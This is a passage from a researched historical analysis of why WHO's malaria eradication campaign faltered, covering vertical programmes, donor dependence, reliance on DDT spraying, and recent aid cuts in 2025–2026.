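The autonomous malaria services that WHO recommended were vertical programmes, the public health term for campaigns against a single disease with their own staff and budget. This arrangement suited spraying because a team could spray a house on schedule whether or not anyone in the village had asked for it.

Surveillance depended heavily on villagers. A mother had to take her feverish child to a clinic, and a nurse had to suspect malaria and take a blood slide. Many districts had no clinics, and the malaria service usually didn't run those that existed. Nájera and colleagues write that the autonomous malaria services concentrated on delivering their work and neglected to build demand for it or involve local people. Many became self-perpetuating organisations with little connection to the general health services. Some countries did involve villagers,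 through networks of "voluntary collaborators" who helped with diagnosis and treatment.

A vertical programme was also difficult to end. When malaria had nearly gone, its workers would spend their days visiting healthy people, and the government would have to either keep paying them or give their work to someone else. The Government of India faced this problem in 1963, when it asked its committee on the maintenance phase what to do with the campaign's technical staff and supervisors once malaria was gone.

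WHO's pre-eradication programme of 1962 was supposed to help governments build a health service that could support surveillance while they made the usual preparations for spraying. It addressed the right problem, but it came seven years after the Assembly had voted for eradication. Nobody had worked out the minimum that a country needed, such as how many clinics, microscopes or trained people per district. Governments continued to develop their basic health services depending mostly on money and politics.

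Wolfe's project in Southern Rhodesia was one attempt to supply such numbers. He remarked that few data existed on disappearing *falciparum* malaria in Africa. He published his own in 1964, when the pre-eradication programme was already two years old.

### Why some households refused

Once or twice a year, for years, families had to clear out food and bedding, let strangers spray the rooms where they slept, and live with insecticide on the walls. Much of the benefit went to other people, because a mosquito usually bites before it lands on the wall and dies. As malaria declined, the benefit became harder to see, while the inconvenience stayed the same. A family could therefore have sensible reasons to refuse.

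Atkinson, Vallely and colleagues (2011) review sixty years of work on infectious diseases in *The architecture and effect of participation*. They describe the argument that people tend to resist measures imposed from above, especially against a disease they consider unimportant. They expect it to be particularly hard to keep people interested in a disease that is disappearing, which is when an eradication campaign needs near-total cooperation. In the example village, skipping one house in five was enough to push R0 back above 1, whether the team had run out of petrol or the owners had locked their doors.

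The programme's managers gave little thought to winning people's cooperation. Most countries set up health education units but seldom gave them the standing or money to be useful. Nájera and colleagues report that social and cultural barriers often prevented people in remote areas from accepting the campaign. Still, refusal was probably not a leading cause of failure. Cohen and colleagues reviewed 75 resurgences and found a lack of community cooperation mentioned in only seven. The true number may be higher, because officials who disregarded villagers' objections probably didn't record them carefully.

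### China and the Huai River Basin

The People's Republic of China was outside WHO during these years and fought malaria in its own way. It too had severe setbacks. According to Cohen and colleagues, reported cases fell from 6.8 million in 1954 to 1.58 million in 1959, then jumped to 10 million in 1960 after natural disasters.

*Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes later malaria control in the Huai River Basin in central China, which had more than 90 percent of the country's reported cases in two large epidemics in the 1960s and 1970s. Health services there concentrated on curing infected people and used mosquito control as a supplement, whereas WHO's programme had relied mainly on spraying. By 1987 most of the basin had fewer than one case per 10,000 people, which was the Expert Committee's stricter threshold.

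Then the local governments cut back on malaria control. The city of Yongcheng had spent an average of 9,820 yuan a year on it, worth about $6,400 today, and employed about 32 people. It spent nothing between 1992 and 2002, and most of the experienced staff left or were replaced. In the county of Guoyang, the malaria staff fell from about six to three. Doctors who had seen no malaria for ten years stopped considering it as a diagnosis, and clinics ran short of drugs and microscopes. Malaria returned in 2003. In 2005, patients in Yongcheng waited an average of six days from their first symptoms to a diagnosis, and one waited 66 days.

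Yongcheng's mayor took charge of the response. In 2006 health workers gave chloroquine and primaquine to about 80,000 people in the four worst townships to clear *vivax* parasites from their blood and livers. In villages where everyone took the drugs, the share of people falling ill dropped from 2.3 to 0.7 percent in a year. Every township health centre began testing people with fever during the malaria season, and Guoyang trained 1,719 health workers in 2007 alone. The basin has had no locally acquired malaria since the end of 2012.

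China now has a timetable for responding to any new case. A doctor reports it within one day, health officials confirm it and assess the risk of spread by the third, and they take any action needed by the seventh. The timetable sets out what people must do when a case appears, unlike the programme's thresholds. It requires a working clinic within reach of the patient, and rural China has a three-tier system of village clinics, township hospitals and county health departments.

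Liu and colleagues conclude that cuts in money, staff and facilities were the main cause of the resurgence. The order of events supports this, but they studied only two places and didn't compare them with areas that had kept their budgets. The recovery doesn't show which measure mattered most, because the authorities introduced many at once and spent far more. From 2007 to 2009, Yongcheng's yearly malaria budget was about 25 times its level before the cuts, after adjusting for inflation, and the basin also received international grants.

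### The case for a separate service

Vertical programmes could work. Soper's inspectors had cleared *Anopheles gambiae* from Brazil with this kind of discipline, and Ceylon's separate malaria service brought the disease down to 17 cases. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a centrally run campaign plans and coordinates work across a whole country more efficiently. Building village organisations takes much longer, and villagers may not choose malaria as their first concern. If a government had waited for good rural clinics before spraying any houses, many people would have died in the meantime.

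Evidence from the Huai River Basin also lends some support to this side. After local governments there merged some specialised health facilities and closed others, they had too few people to look for malaria. General health services can take over surveillance only if some of their staff have the time and training to do it.

But the countries that eliminated malaria under the programme were mostly those that already had strong malaria control, so their success is not clear evidence for separate services. Some also relied on community participation. Atkinson and colleagues count Taiwan among the successes of this approach, although it also sprayed intensively. The evidence for participation is limited. Only four of the 60 papers they reviewed measured its effect on disease, two of them on malaria. All four found significant reductions, but with some risk of bias.

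Sri Lanka eventually combined the two approaches. It kept its specialised Anti-Malaria Campaign, which dates from 1911 and still sets policy, trains staff and investigates cases. Ordinary clinics and hospitals now test patients with fever, and the specialists go out to look for more infections when a case turns up or a group is at high risk.

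## Dependence on a few donors

Surveillance workers had to keep visiting houses for years after most families had stopped seeing malaria. The cost was hardest to justify during those years, and the United States was paying part of it in dozens of countries.

### Who paid

The governments of malarious countries paid much of the cost of their own campaigns. Nearly 90 countries had a national malaria programme at one time, and their total spending is hard to estimate because it was spread over so many budgets. Foreign money came mainly through United States bilateral aid (grants and loans made directly to other governments), UNICEF support for national campaigns, and WHO's Malaria Special Account.

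The clearest figures are American and come from *Malaria Control In Developing Countries* (1982), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

| Where American money for malaria went | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral aid | early 1950s to 1970 | about $522 million |
| Bilateral aid | 1970 to 1981 | about $151 million |
| Malaria work within the general budgets of WHO, UNICEF and two other international bodies | 1955 to 1980 | almost $89 million |
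| Special malaria funds of WHO and of the Pan American Health Organization | from 1955 | over $42 million |

Bilateral aid paid for insecticide, drugs, vehicles, sprayers, laboratory equipment and training. At the campaign's peak in the 1960s, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had almost 70 full-time advisers in 26 countries and sent supplies to ten more. UNICEF's contribution is hard to separate from American money, because the United States also helped fund UNICEF's general budget.

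The United States provided more than 85 percent of WHO's Special Account, according to Nájera and colleagues. Even if all the money in the last row of the table had gone into the account, its total would have been only about $50 million, less than a tenth of American bilateral aid up to 1970. But the account helped pay for WHO's technical advice to governments.

### The American stop of 1963

The United States stopped paying into the Special Account in 1963, which considerably reduced the technical help WHO could offer. Ceylon stopped most of its spraying that April and then had to rely on surveillance, while other countries had only just begun to build up their health services under the pre-eradication programme of 1962. The cut came at a bad time because governments at both stages needed good advice at least as much as DDT.

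American bilateral aid for malaria continued, so this was not a general retreat. Nájera and colleagues give no reason for the stop. One possible reason is that the time allowed for the campaign had run out. The timetable that UNICEF's board heard in 1955 totalled seven or eight years, and 1963 was eight years after the Assembly's vote. The dates fit this explanation, but they don't prove that anyone in Washington reasoned this way.

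### India after the American DDT

India had an estimated 100 million cases of malaria a year in the early twentieth century. At the end of the 1950s the United States supplied DDT for the national eradication campaign, and by 1965 India had only about 100,000 cases. The American commitment then ended. India could neither buy nor make enough DDT to replace the American supply, and in 1965–66 it had over 30 percent less than it needed. By 1976 it had 6 million cases, according to Cohen and colleagues.

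The first figure is an estimate for the whole population, while the later ones look like counts of the cases that health workers found, so the true fall before 1965 may have been smaller than a thousandfold. But even in 1976 India seems to have had much less malaria than at the start of the century, so the American DDT was not wasted.

A 30 percent shortage of DDT could be enough to let malaria keep spreading. In the example village, where complete spraying cut R0 from 30 to 0.7, leaving three houses in ten unsprayed at random raises it to about 2.6. India could reduce the effect of a shortage by sending its DDT to the worst districts, and districts in the consolidation phase needed none for routine spraying. But any district where malaria reappeared needed DDT again at short notice.

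Cohen and colleagues call the lack of DDT a likely key factor in India's resurgence, but it can hardly be the whole explanation for a peak ten years later. If cases grew steadily from 1965 to 1976, they doubled about every 22 months, far more slowly than in Ceylon, so India had several years to respond. Writers have proposed many other causes, from war to households that refused spraying, but only lack of resources and poor administration have been supported by detailed analysis. DDT still partly worked despite widespread resistance, and alternatives were available to anyone who could pay for them. A strong La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that changes rainfall elsewhere, also contributed to severe epidemics in the region in 1975–1976.

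### A district budget in the Kenyan highlands

In the western highlands of Kenya, three WHO-supported rounds of dieldrin spraying cut the share of people carrying parasites to between 0.5 and 2 percent. In 1957 the local government had to take over the cost. Spraying cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so the government would have had to double that budget or give up all its other health work, and it stopped spraying. By 1959 there had been a "striking increase" in malaria.

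The district is hard to blame for this, because its people had other diseases too and a clinic treats all of them. The organisers had made the mistake earlier, when they started a programme that the district could not afford to continue until it was safe to stop. Similar handovers went wrong in other places where a donor had agreed to pay for a fixed number of years.

### How a deadline won the money and lost it

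Planners gave donors a date when they could stop paying, so donors who would never have agreed to fund spraying indefinitely could agree to support a campaign. But this also meant that a campaign could lose its funding either because it was succeeding or because it had fallen behind schedule.

The first danger is that spraying looks like worse value as it succeeds. Spraying every house in a district costs about the same whether 100,000 people there have malaria or only 100, so the cost per case rises a thousandfold as cases fall from the first figure to the second. A finance minister then sees a large budget for a rare disease. The budget should be compared with the cases that would return if spraying stopped, but nobody sees those cases while spraying continues. Cohen and colleagues call this the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox.

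Donors' reasons are not always on record, but in some countries they seem to have withdrawn money because malaria had declined. Thailand's donors phased out bilateral aid for malaria in 1970, a year after the share of blood slides with parasites had fallen to 1.7 percent. Within six years the share had risen to 8 percent. In Swaziland (now Eswatini), people stopped regarding malaria as a public health problem in the 1950s. Funding cuts followed, and by the end of the 1960s the malaria programme had shrunk from 36 staff to seven. Epidemics with thousands of cases came afterwards.

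In 1976, seven years after the programme ended, USAID's own auditors concluded that the United States had largely dismantled its machinery for fighting malaria worldwide. According to GAO, they attributed this to tighter aid budgets, new priorities, and an assumption that outbreaks would continue to decline. In many countries, however, the decline depended on the work that officials were cutting.

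Apparent failure could be just as damaging. An American-funded project in Zanzibar in the 1980s ended with about $1 million unspent because people had come to see it as a failure. On Pemba, Zanzibar's second-largest island, the share of people with malaria rose from 23 percent in 1989 to over 60 percent in 1994.

The Cold War had helped to raise money for the programme, but some donors later withdrew for political reasons unrelated to malaria. Indonesia's DDT programme protected 17 million people by 1959, but the country cut it back after American help ended during the political turmoil of the early 1960s. Cases there rose from fewer than 6,000 in 1963 to 346,000 in 1973, though resistance to insecticides and drugs probably contributed. In Ethiopia, USAID and WHO stopped their funding in 1974 after a military regime overthrew the government. Spray teams treated 117,040 houses that year and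 8,139 in 1985.

Dependence on donors did not always lead to failure. Taiwan relied on foreign money and had a high potential for transmission, yet it got rid of malaria for good. A time limit was therefore workable for countries that could finish within it. It was dangerous for the others, and donors seldom had a plan for them.

Cohen and colleagues propose funding malaria work like childhood vaccination, which governments budget for every year even though hardly anyone sees measles any more. Funding would then no longer fall as malaria became rare, but donors would have to keep paying indefinitely, which the promoters of eradication had promised they would not have to do. Quite possibly nobody could have raised as much money on those terms in 1955.

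### UNICEF's withdrawal and the prices of the 1970s

After the World Health Assembly retreated from eradication in 1969, UNICEF and other major partners moved their support from malaria programmes to general health programmes. Nájera and colleagues link this directly to the recognition that eradication could not be a short campaign.

Their choice was defensible. The programme had failed in many places because clinics were missing or weak, and general health programmes could build them. But clinics take years to build, and mosquitoes were already infecting people in districts that had lost their spray teams.

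The economic crisis of the early 1970s reduced malaria budgets further, while oil shortages raised the price of insecticide. A malaria service with a fixed budget could spray fewer houses each year even if no donor withdrew. Wages were hard to cut because spraymen had unionised. The professional staff who might have redesigned the work were leaving. Services often kept spraying the areas they already protected best, on the grounds that this preserved earlier gains, which left less for the areas with the most malaria.

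American bilateral aid for malaria averaged roughly $26 million a year in the 1950s and 1960s and about half that from 1970 to 1981, not adjusted for the high inflation of the 1970s. Most of the later money paid for imported supplies for five countries. At the end of 1981, USAID had two of its own malaria advisers left overseas. Reported cases outside Africa doubled between 1972 and 1980, to almost 7.8 million.

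Keusch, Kilama and colleagues (2010) cite donor fatigue as one of several reasons for abandoning eradication in *The Global Health System*. They estimate that international contributions to malaria control totalled about $364 million from 1975 to 1994. The United States alone had given more than that in bilateral aid by 1970.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

According to WHO, foreign donors still provided 56 percent of the $3.9 billion in malaria funding in 2024, and the countries with malaria provided the rest. The total was only 42 percent of the target for 2025.

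In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze American foreign aid, including payments for work already under way. *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes the effects on malaria programmes. A waiver in February allowed life-saving services to continue, but the organisations that provided them struggled to get permission and payment. The administration then dissolved USAID, which had handled 96 percent of American bilateral malaria aid in the 2023 financial year. It terminated 80 percent of the 157 global health awards that included malaria work.

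Congress, however, continued to vote about $1 billion a year for malaria, so much of the initial damage came from losing the organisation that spent the money and ordered the drugs. Congress did reduce the American contribution to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the other large channel for malaria money, from $1.65 billion in 2024 to $1.25 billion in 2026.

The United States has also left WHO. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* reports that WHO cut almost 3,000 posts, 22 percent of its staff, in the first half of 2025. As in 1963, the loss of American money left WHO less able to help countries when they had more to organise for themselves.

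The administration is now negotiating multi-year agreements with individual countries, and it wants most of them to pay for their own health programmes by the time the agreements end. This repeats the 1957 handover in the Kenyan highlands on a much larger scale, and the outcome will again depend on what local budgets can cover. Kenya's health minister says his country needs 17.7 billion shillings a year for its malaria strategy and has 2.66 billion, a gap of 85 percent.

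That figure comes from *Progress against malaria*, a report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. The report also gives 3.64 million confirmed cases in Kenya for the twelve months to September 2026, down from 5.54 million in 2023. In Burkina Faso, cases fell by 32 percent and deaths by 44 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Malawi had about 1.8 million cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million a year earlier, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026).

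These declines don't fit a simple prediction that malaria rises as soon as aid falls. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, Sands (2025), head of the Global Fund, expected the figures for 2025 to show more cases and deaths worldwide. That may still prove right, since WHO's latest yearly figures, published in December 2025, end before the American cuts began. WHO reported 282 million cases worldwide in 2024, about 9 million more than in 2023.

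Part of the explanation may be that the cuts take time to have an effect. Malawi's malaria programme credits nets that it distributed in 2024 and 2025, and a net keeps protecting a family after the donor has left. Emergency work also helped. WHO reports that countries and their partners kept most net distributions and seasonal drug campaigns on track. Clinics short of tests may also be confirming fewer cases. The fall in deaths makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation in Burkina Faso, but it will be hard to check elsewhere because, according to WHO, the cuts led countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys.

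Reports from other places are worse. In northern Zambia, house spraying stopped for lack of money, and a clinical researcher told CIDRAP News, in *'We are worried'*, that hospital admissions for malaria were rising. A doctor who works in the region said the malaria death rate at some clinics in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was three times higher in January than a year earlier. She blamed severe shortages of drugs that USAID used to supply. These accounts come from a few places and include no comparison with areas that kept their supplies.

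Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda have also had more cases, which allAfrica's *Southern Africa* attributes to funding cuts, though floods in early 2026 also drove up malaria in Mozambique. The same article reports that the Global Fund's allocations to countries for 2026–2028 are on average 18 percent lower than before, and that elimination work has lost priority. When money is short, health services sensibly protect the people most likely to die, which leaves less money for finding the last cases in places with almost no malaria.

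### A year without spraying on Bioko Island

Researchers have measured a shorter interruption much more precisely on Bioko, an island of about 270,000 people in Equatorial Guinea. Spray teams have treated houses there since 2004, and malaria has fallen greatly. In 2024, negotiations with funders dragged on, and most prevention stopped until an agreement in July. Spraying resumed in late September and continued until December. The interruption came before the American cuts, so they did not cause it.

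Galick, Hergott and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* that public clinics confirmed 15,121 malaria cases in 2024, 41 percent more than the average for 2021–2023. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the island could have avoided about a quarter of these cases, or some 3,800, without the interruption (uncertainty range 12 to 36 percent). In a yearly household survey, which tests people whether or not they feel ill, the share with malaria parasites rose from 12.9 to 15.9 percent, a level the island had last seen about ten years earlier.

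A new public hospital opened in January 2024, and its patients may account for some of the additional cases. But cases fell quickly both there and elsewhere once spraying resumed, which points to the lack of insecticide as a cause. The rise in infections was clear only in the district around the capital, Malabo, and two other districts had somewhat fewer infections than expected from earlier years.

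By the end of 2024, monthly cases had returned to about what the researchers would have expected without the interruption. Bioko recovered within months partly because it still had a malaria service to restart. Its clinics also had tests and drugs throughout, and people kept using their nets. Galick and colleagues expect a longer or more complete interruption to do more harm. The American freeze of 2025 halted deliveries of nets and drugs as well as spraying.

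## Confidence in a single method

Donors in the 1950s funded a particular method as well as a goal. In September 1955, four months after the Assembly's vote, UNICEF's regional director for the Americas told its executive board that control and eradication were as different as night and day. He called control "a primitive technique" and said that people now knew exactly what schedule an eradication campaign would follow (Nájera and colleagues quote the speech).

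The board based its spending on this view. According to UNICEF's *Report of the Executive Board (8-15 September 1955)* (1955), it would give first priority to new malaria projects that aimed at eradication, and would fund existing control projects only while governments tried to convert them to eradication. A government that wanted aid had to set up a national malaria service, pass a law that let its workers enter houses, and pledge its own money until spraying could stop. Mexico received $2.4 million, the largest sum the board had granted to a long-range programme at one session.

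Yet the same report stated that the technique had "not yet been proved" south of the Sahara. The board gave about $555,000 to malaria control projects in five countries and territories there, so that malariologists could work out how to interrupt transmission. Elsewhere it treated the technique as proven, largely because of a few early successes.

### What the early successes had besides DDT

The best-known successes were in Greece, Italy, the United States and Venezuela. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* notes that the evidence from Greece showed almost complete interruption of transmission in selected areas. Of the four countries, only Venezuela lies in the tropics, and it had an unusually good malaria service before it had any DDT.

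Arnoldo Gabaldón opened that service in 1936, nine years before he heard in Washington what DDT could do. He had engineers, commissions that distributed quinine, and from 1937 a school that trained doctors and inspectors. *Malaria Control and Elimination, Venezuela, 1800s–1970s* describes how his staff surveyed malaria, mosquitoes and their habitats throughout the country. His spray teams therefore started with good information about where malaria was.

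The American programme of 1947 covered 13 southeastern states. According to *The importance of vector control for the control and elimination of vector-borne*, it combined house spraying with drainage and the removal of breeding places, and built on earlier work, including mosquito control around wartime army bases. In 1949 the country declared that malaria was no longer a significant public health problem. In Italy, yearly malaria deaths had fallen from 58 to 6 per 100,000 people between the late 1880s and 1912–1914, after the state began to provide free quinine.

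DDT deserves much of the credit for finally eliminating malaria in these cases, and it worked far faster than any earlier method. But the cases couldn't show how well spraying would work without the surveys, drains, doctors and decades of earlier effort. Nájera and colleagues find a similar history in most of the countries on WHO's official list of successes. The Ross Institute's *Insecticides* (1976), a bulletin published after the programme ended, observed that "the easier victories against malaria" had by then been won.

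### Sardinia, 1946–1950

The Rockefeller Foundation's campaign in Sardinia was an experiment with an uncertain outcome, but it later became an argument for eradication. *Program to Eradicate Malaria in Sardinia, 1946–1950* (Tognotti, 2009) reconstructs the campaign from letters and diaries. The foundation wanted to know whether it could wipe out a native mosquito, *Anopheles labranchiae*, as Soper's men had wiped out a newly arrived one in Brazil, while the Italian authorities wanted to be rid of malaria. UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency, helped pay for the campaign.

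John Austin Kerr, the first superintendent, soon found that this mosquito would be much harder to remove than Brazil's. It bred in marshes and mountain streams, and the island had perhaps a million places where it might be breeding. In the summer of 1946 Kerr asked for at least a year of ecological field studies. Soper wrote to the foundation's scientific director: "It is indeed to be regretted that the word 'ecology' was ever invented".

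Kerr became convinced that the eradication attempt would fail and told his superiors so, and the foundation later replaced him. Their letters show that they were also worried about money and politics. A visiting parasitologist warned that the project could lose its UNRRA money if it was delayed. Another official wrote in September 1947 that the foundation could not abandon the project without a thorough trial, because it had already spent a large sum of other people's money and Italian communists would exploit the failure.

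In 1948, 30,000 men in Sardinia cleared vegetation, drained swamps and treated water with insecticide, while aircraft spread more. The mosquito *Anopheles labranchiae* survived, but recorded malaria cases fell from 74,641 in 1946 to 1,314 in 1949, and the only cases in 1950 were relapses. The Rockefeller Foundation's leaders gradually came to present the campaign as a success. Tognotti thinks that their emphasis on the disappearance of malaria sustained the idea of eradication until the 1955 World Health Assembly.

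They had some justification, because Sardinia showed that malaria can disappear while its mosquitoes remain, a central assumption of WHO's plan. Russell told an Italian colleague that a negative answer about the mosquito would be of great value to science. But the campaign was hard to interpret as a test of DDT alone. House spraying probably caused most of the decline in malaria, since teams had sprayed about 85 percent of towns and villages by June 1947 and cases in 1948 were already four-fifths below the 1946 level. Tognotti agrees that spraying would have been enough to interrupt transmission, but she attributes the lasting result partly to the island's isolation, to decades of further mosquito control, and to a population long used to quinine and drainage. Yearly malaria deaths there had already fallen from about 2,000 in the 1890s to 88 in 1940, before anyone sprayed DDT.

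### The claim of a "dodgy dossier"

Colin Sutherland, a senior lecturer at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), argued that WHO had fought malaria in the tropics on the basis of faulty information (LSHTM, *'Dodgy dossier' partly to blame for failure of war against malaria*, 2008). He said planners took methods that had worked in the United States, Greece and Italy and used them in tropical countries, despite existing evidence that they would not work there, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa.

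In 1950 the entomologist Muirhead Thomson reported that DDT had killed almost none of the mosquitoes that entered his experimental huts in Tanganyika. Davidson's *Experiments on the Effect of Residual Insecticides in Houses against Anopheles gambiae* describes similar trials at Taveta in Kenya, using huts like ordinary East African houses. Window traps caught the mosquitoes as they left so that he could count the survivors. DDT killed more than Muirhead Thomson had found, but a significant proportion of both main African vectors escaped unharmed.

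The African evidence was thus a disputed warning, and the larger field trials had hardly begun when the Assembly voted. The dispute at Kampala in 1950 adds little to Sutherland's case, because it was about lost immunity rather than whether DDT kills mosquitoes.

The promoters were fairly open about Africa, although the word "dossier" also suggests that somebody misrepresented the evidence. Russell had conceded the difficulty to the Assembly, and UNICEF's board included the same doubt in its published report. The promoters' mistake was to adopt a worldwide goal and a fixed method before they knew whether the method would work where malaria was worst.

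Sutherland's argument also cannot explain most of the failures. WHO left most of tropical Africa out of the programme, and malaria returned to Ceylon and India after DDT had greatly reduced it. Taiwan, which straddles the Tropic of Cancer, got rid of the disease with intensive house spraying. In Brazil, reported cases dropped from 6 million to 37,000, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*. The argument is strongest for places such as southern Mexico, where mosquitoes avoided sprayed walls. If planners had taken the evidence from the African huts seriously, they might have looked for this behaviour there years before the mid-1960s.

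### What spraying replaced

Most campaigns gave up draining marshes and protecting people from bites, and at first they treated drugs as redundant too. Nájera and colleagues write that supporters of eradication came to see the older measures as both unnecessary and harmful to eradication. Soper had already advised Brazil in 1947 to end its systematic drug treatment projects in malarious areas, because he wanted the money spent on fighting mosquitoes. Russell did not entirely agree, since he thought doctors had a duty to treat the sick.

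The older measures had worked better than their abandonment suggests. *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history* (Baird, 2019) describes "species sanitation", which meant identifying the mosquito that carried malaria in a particular place and changing only the conditions it needed to breed. On Java, the Indonesian malariologist Raden Soesilo studied *Anopheles aconitus*, which bred in flooded rice fields. He found that its larvae were most numerous at certain times and had farmers flush the fields then. The share of people with enlarged spleens, a sign of repeated malaria, fell from about 90 percent to less than 5 percent within a decade.

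Baird also cites a systematic review in which such environmental methods reduced measures of malaria by 88 percent on average. That figure probably overstates their effect, because people are more likely to publish results from places where drainage or flushing worked. The methods also had to be designed separately for each place, so WHO could not simply order them for a whole country.

They would have been useful alongside DDT even if they could not have replaced it. In the example village, skipping one house in five left R0 at about 1.7, so malaria persisted. If drainage had also halved the number of mosquitoes, R0 would have been about 0.85. Bed nets that prevented three bites in ten would have had about the same effect, because the formula squares the biting rate. A campaign that used several methods could therefore have succeeded despite some mistakes in each, without the almost perfect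 spraying needed when spraying was the only method.

Losing the other methods made problems harder to notice and harder to fix. To flush a rice field at the right time, someone had to keep examining its larvae, and would probably have seen when a new mosquito species arrived or the season shifted. A doctor who regularly treated malaria would have noticed a rise in fever cases. When DDT failed or ran out, the malaria service had no other method in working order. Baird finds no sign of a "Plan B" in what WHO published after its retreat.

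The terms of international funding discouraged governments from trying other methods. Nájera and colleagues report that funds became available only to countries that accepted both the goal and the means in the Expert Committee's reports. A ministry that wanted to spray one province and combine drainage with treatment in another had to find the money itself. As a result, few countries could compare methods to learn which suited which conditions. China, which was outside WHO, chose its own approach, and a later writer praised its "sensible semi-defiance of WHO dictates".

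Even supporters saw the risk in such conditions. The American member of WHO's executive board, Van Zile Hyde, had once told Brock Chisholm that worldwide eradication could be "pushed to conclusion". In January 1956 he warned the board that some countries had more urgent health problems and that it would be unrealistic for WHO to keep applying its criteria rigidly, as *Re-imagining the control of malaria in tropical Africa during the early years* recounts.

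### Managers in place of malariologists

A malariologist of the 1930s was usually a field scientist who worked out why a particular valley had malaria and what might stop it. The eradication campaigns needed people to run stores, lorries and payrolls. Nájera and colleagues argue that the Expert Committee did not realise how much the large organisations it designed would change the profession.

WHO opened Malaria Eradication Training Centres in several countries, and campaigns preferred to recruit young people trained there. Campaign leaders considered the experience of older malariologists superfluous, or even harmful if it led them to keep adapting the plan to local conditions. This was understandable in an organisation that wanted every district to follow the same schedule, but those adaptations often reflected useful local knowledge, including facts about mosquitoes that the planners may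 not have known.

The new managers used the strict supervision that Soper had made famous. Litsios recounts that an ammunition dump near Rio de Janeiro exploded when one of Soper's inspectors was scheduled to be inside. Soper sent condolences and a death benefit to the man's wife. When the inspector came to work the next day, Soper fired him because his survival showed that he had not followed his schedule.

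Supervision of this kind is a good way to catch a sprayman who skips a house, but it doesn't reveal when mosquitoes leave a properly sprayed house alive, because the records show a completed job. A campaign needs entomologists to discover this, and they must catch mosquitoes at night and have time to investigate results that don't fit the plan.

Such people became scarcer. The planners saw little need for further research because they assumed they already knew everything eradication required. The malaria researcher Ian McGregor wrote in 1982 that support for research had "contracted swiftly" throughout the world, even for work on insecticides and drugs. Training suffered too, since few people would prepare for a career in a disease that was expected to disappear soon. McGregor gives no figures in the passage that Nájera and colleagues quote, but their own account supports him. They add that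 the dull routine of the campaigns later drove professional staff away.

According to Baird's earlier paper, *Malaria control by commodities without practical malariology*, DDT had "decimated" the older field science, and after the programme failed, most malaria services, disappointed with mosquito control, neglected or abandoned their remaining entomologists. Research revived from the late 1960s, but the gap between researchers and malaria services lasted much longer. In 1985 an Indian evaluation committee described "a curious rivalry" between the country's malaria programme and outside research bodies. The programme could not do research itself or use other people's findings.

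### Advice that went unanswered

Cora Du Bois, the cultural anthropologist whom Chisholm had valued above a hundred malaria teams, joined WHO for a year. From India she wrote almost weekly to Chandra Mani, a malariologist and WHO's regional director in New Delhi. In June 1950 she suggested that the malaria teams would do better as part of "a broad development experiment".

Litsios found no record that Mani replied to any of her letters. The records may be incomplete, but Russell also noted that Mani disliked having an anthropologist in malaria work. No one can say how much her advice would have changed, but remote communities later refused spraying for social and cultural reasons that the campaigns had not studied. An anthropologist could have asked about those reasons before the spraying teams arrived.

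Some WHO officials welcomed such advice. The ethnologist Jean-Paul Lebeuf worked for its African office for several years in the early 1950s, and WHO's deputy director-general wrote of the "absolute necessity" of ethnological studies in all health work. In 1953 Candau told a WHO committee on sanitation, chaired by George Macdonald, that rural programmes could not succeed unless villagers took an active part. Two years later both men were backing a campaign that made little use of this insight, perhaps because they expected spraying to work whether or not villagers took an interest.

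Gabaldón had helped found WHO's malaria committee and sat on it for most of its sessions, and the programme's supporters cited his results in Venezuela as a model success. But he rejected part of the programme's approach. He did not aim for total eradication throughout the country, and he was willing to repeat spraying each season, like a periodic vaccination campaign. According to Litsios, this antagonised both Soper and WHO.

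Soper came to disagree with WHO too, for the opposite reason. He thought it was dooming the campaign by waiting for general health services to develop. He wrote this plainly only in his diary, in 1964. His public criticism was so vague that the delegates who debated in the 1960s whether eradication was feasible never heard or answered his case for a stricter campaign.

Officials had little encouragement to report bad news. In a paper prepared for governments in the Eastern Mediterranean, WHO declared that the word "failure" was "not accepted in the philosophy of malaria eradication". This was partly a call for persistence, and the paper provided for yearly adjustments after setbacks. But it treated every setback as a reason for more effort towards the same goal. A manager had no accepted way to report that spraying could not achieve that goal in a particular district.

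### The case for uniform rules

Soesilo's method for Java needed someone with his knowledge of mosquitoes, and few districts had such a person. With a standard plan, a few experts could advise dozens of governments at once. Each ministry could work out from it how many sprayers, lorries and tonnes of insecticide to order, and donors could budget for them. UNICEF normally provided a year's supply of insecticide, plus four months' stock in case a delivery was late. Nájera and colleagues call the programme the first in global health to aim at total coverage, and they say that its demand for perfection spurred on countries that had, or could build, the organisation to meet it. If every district had designed its own campaign, many would probably still have been planning when resistance appeared.

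Delaying a campaign because of doubts could also do harm. If the Rockefeller Foundation had paused its work in Sardinia for Kerr's year of studies, UNRRA might have closed before it approved another budget, and many more people would have caught malaria. But Kerr doubted only that the mosquito would disappear. The foundation could have accepted his doubt and concentrated on spraying houses, which would have protected people just as well and probably cost less.

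The planners of WHO's later smallpox programme took the malaria failure into account. The programme gave countries principles and examples of methods instead of directives, fitted each campaign into the national health service, and treated continuing research as essential. Its success shows that a worldwide programme can share one goal without prescribing every step. But smallpox was easier to eradicate, because there was a good vaccine and mosquitoes don't spread it, so this success doesn't prove that flexible rules would have eradicated malaria.

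Donors also might not have refused to pay for a plan that admitted its gaps. UNICEF's board knew in 1955 that nobody had proved the technique in tropical Africa, and it funded work there partly for that reason. But it gave this work less than a quarter of what it gave Mexico in the same week.

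## The 1969 decision, the results, and the weight of each cause

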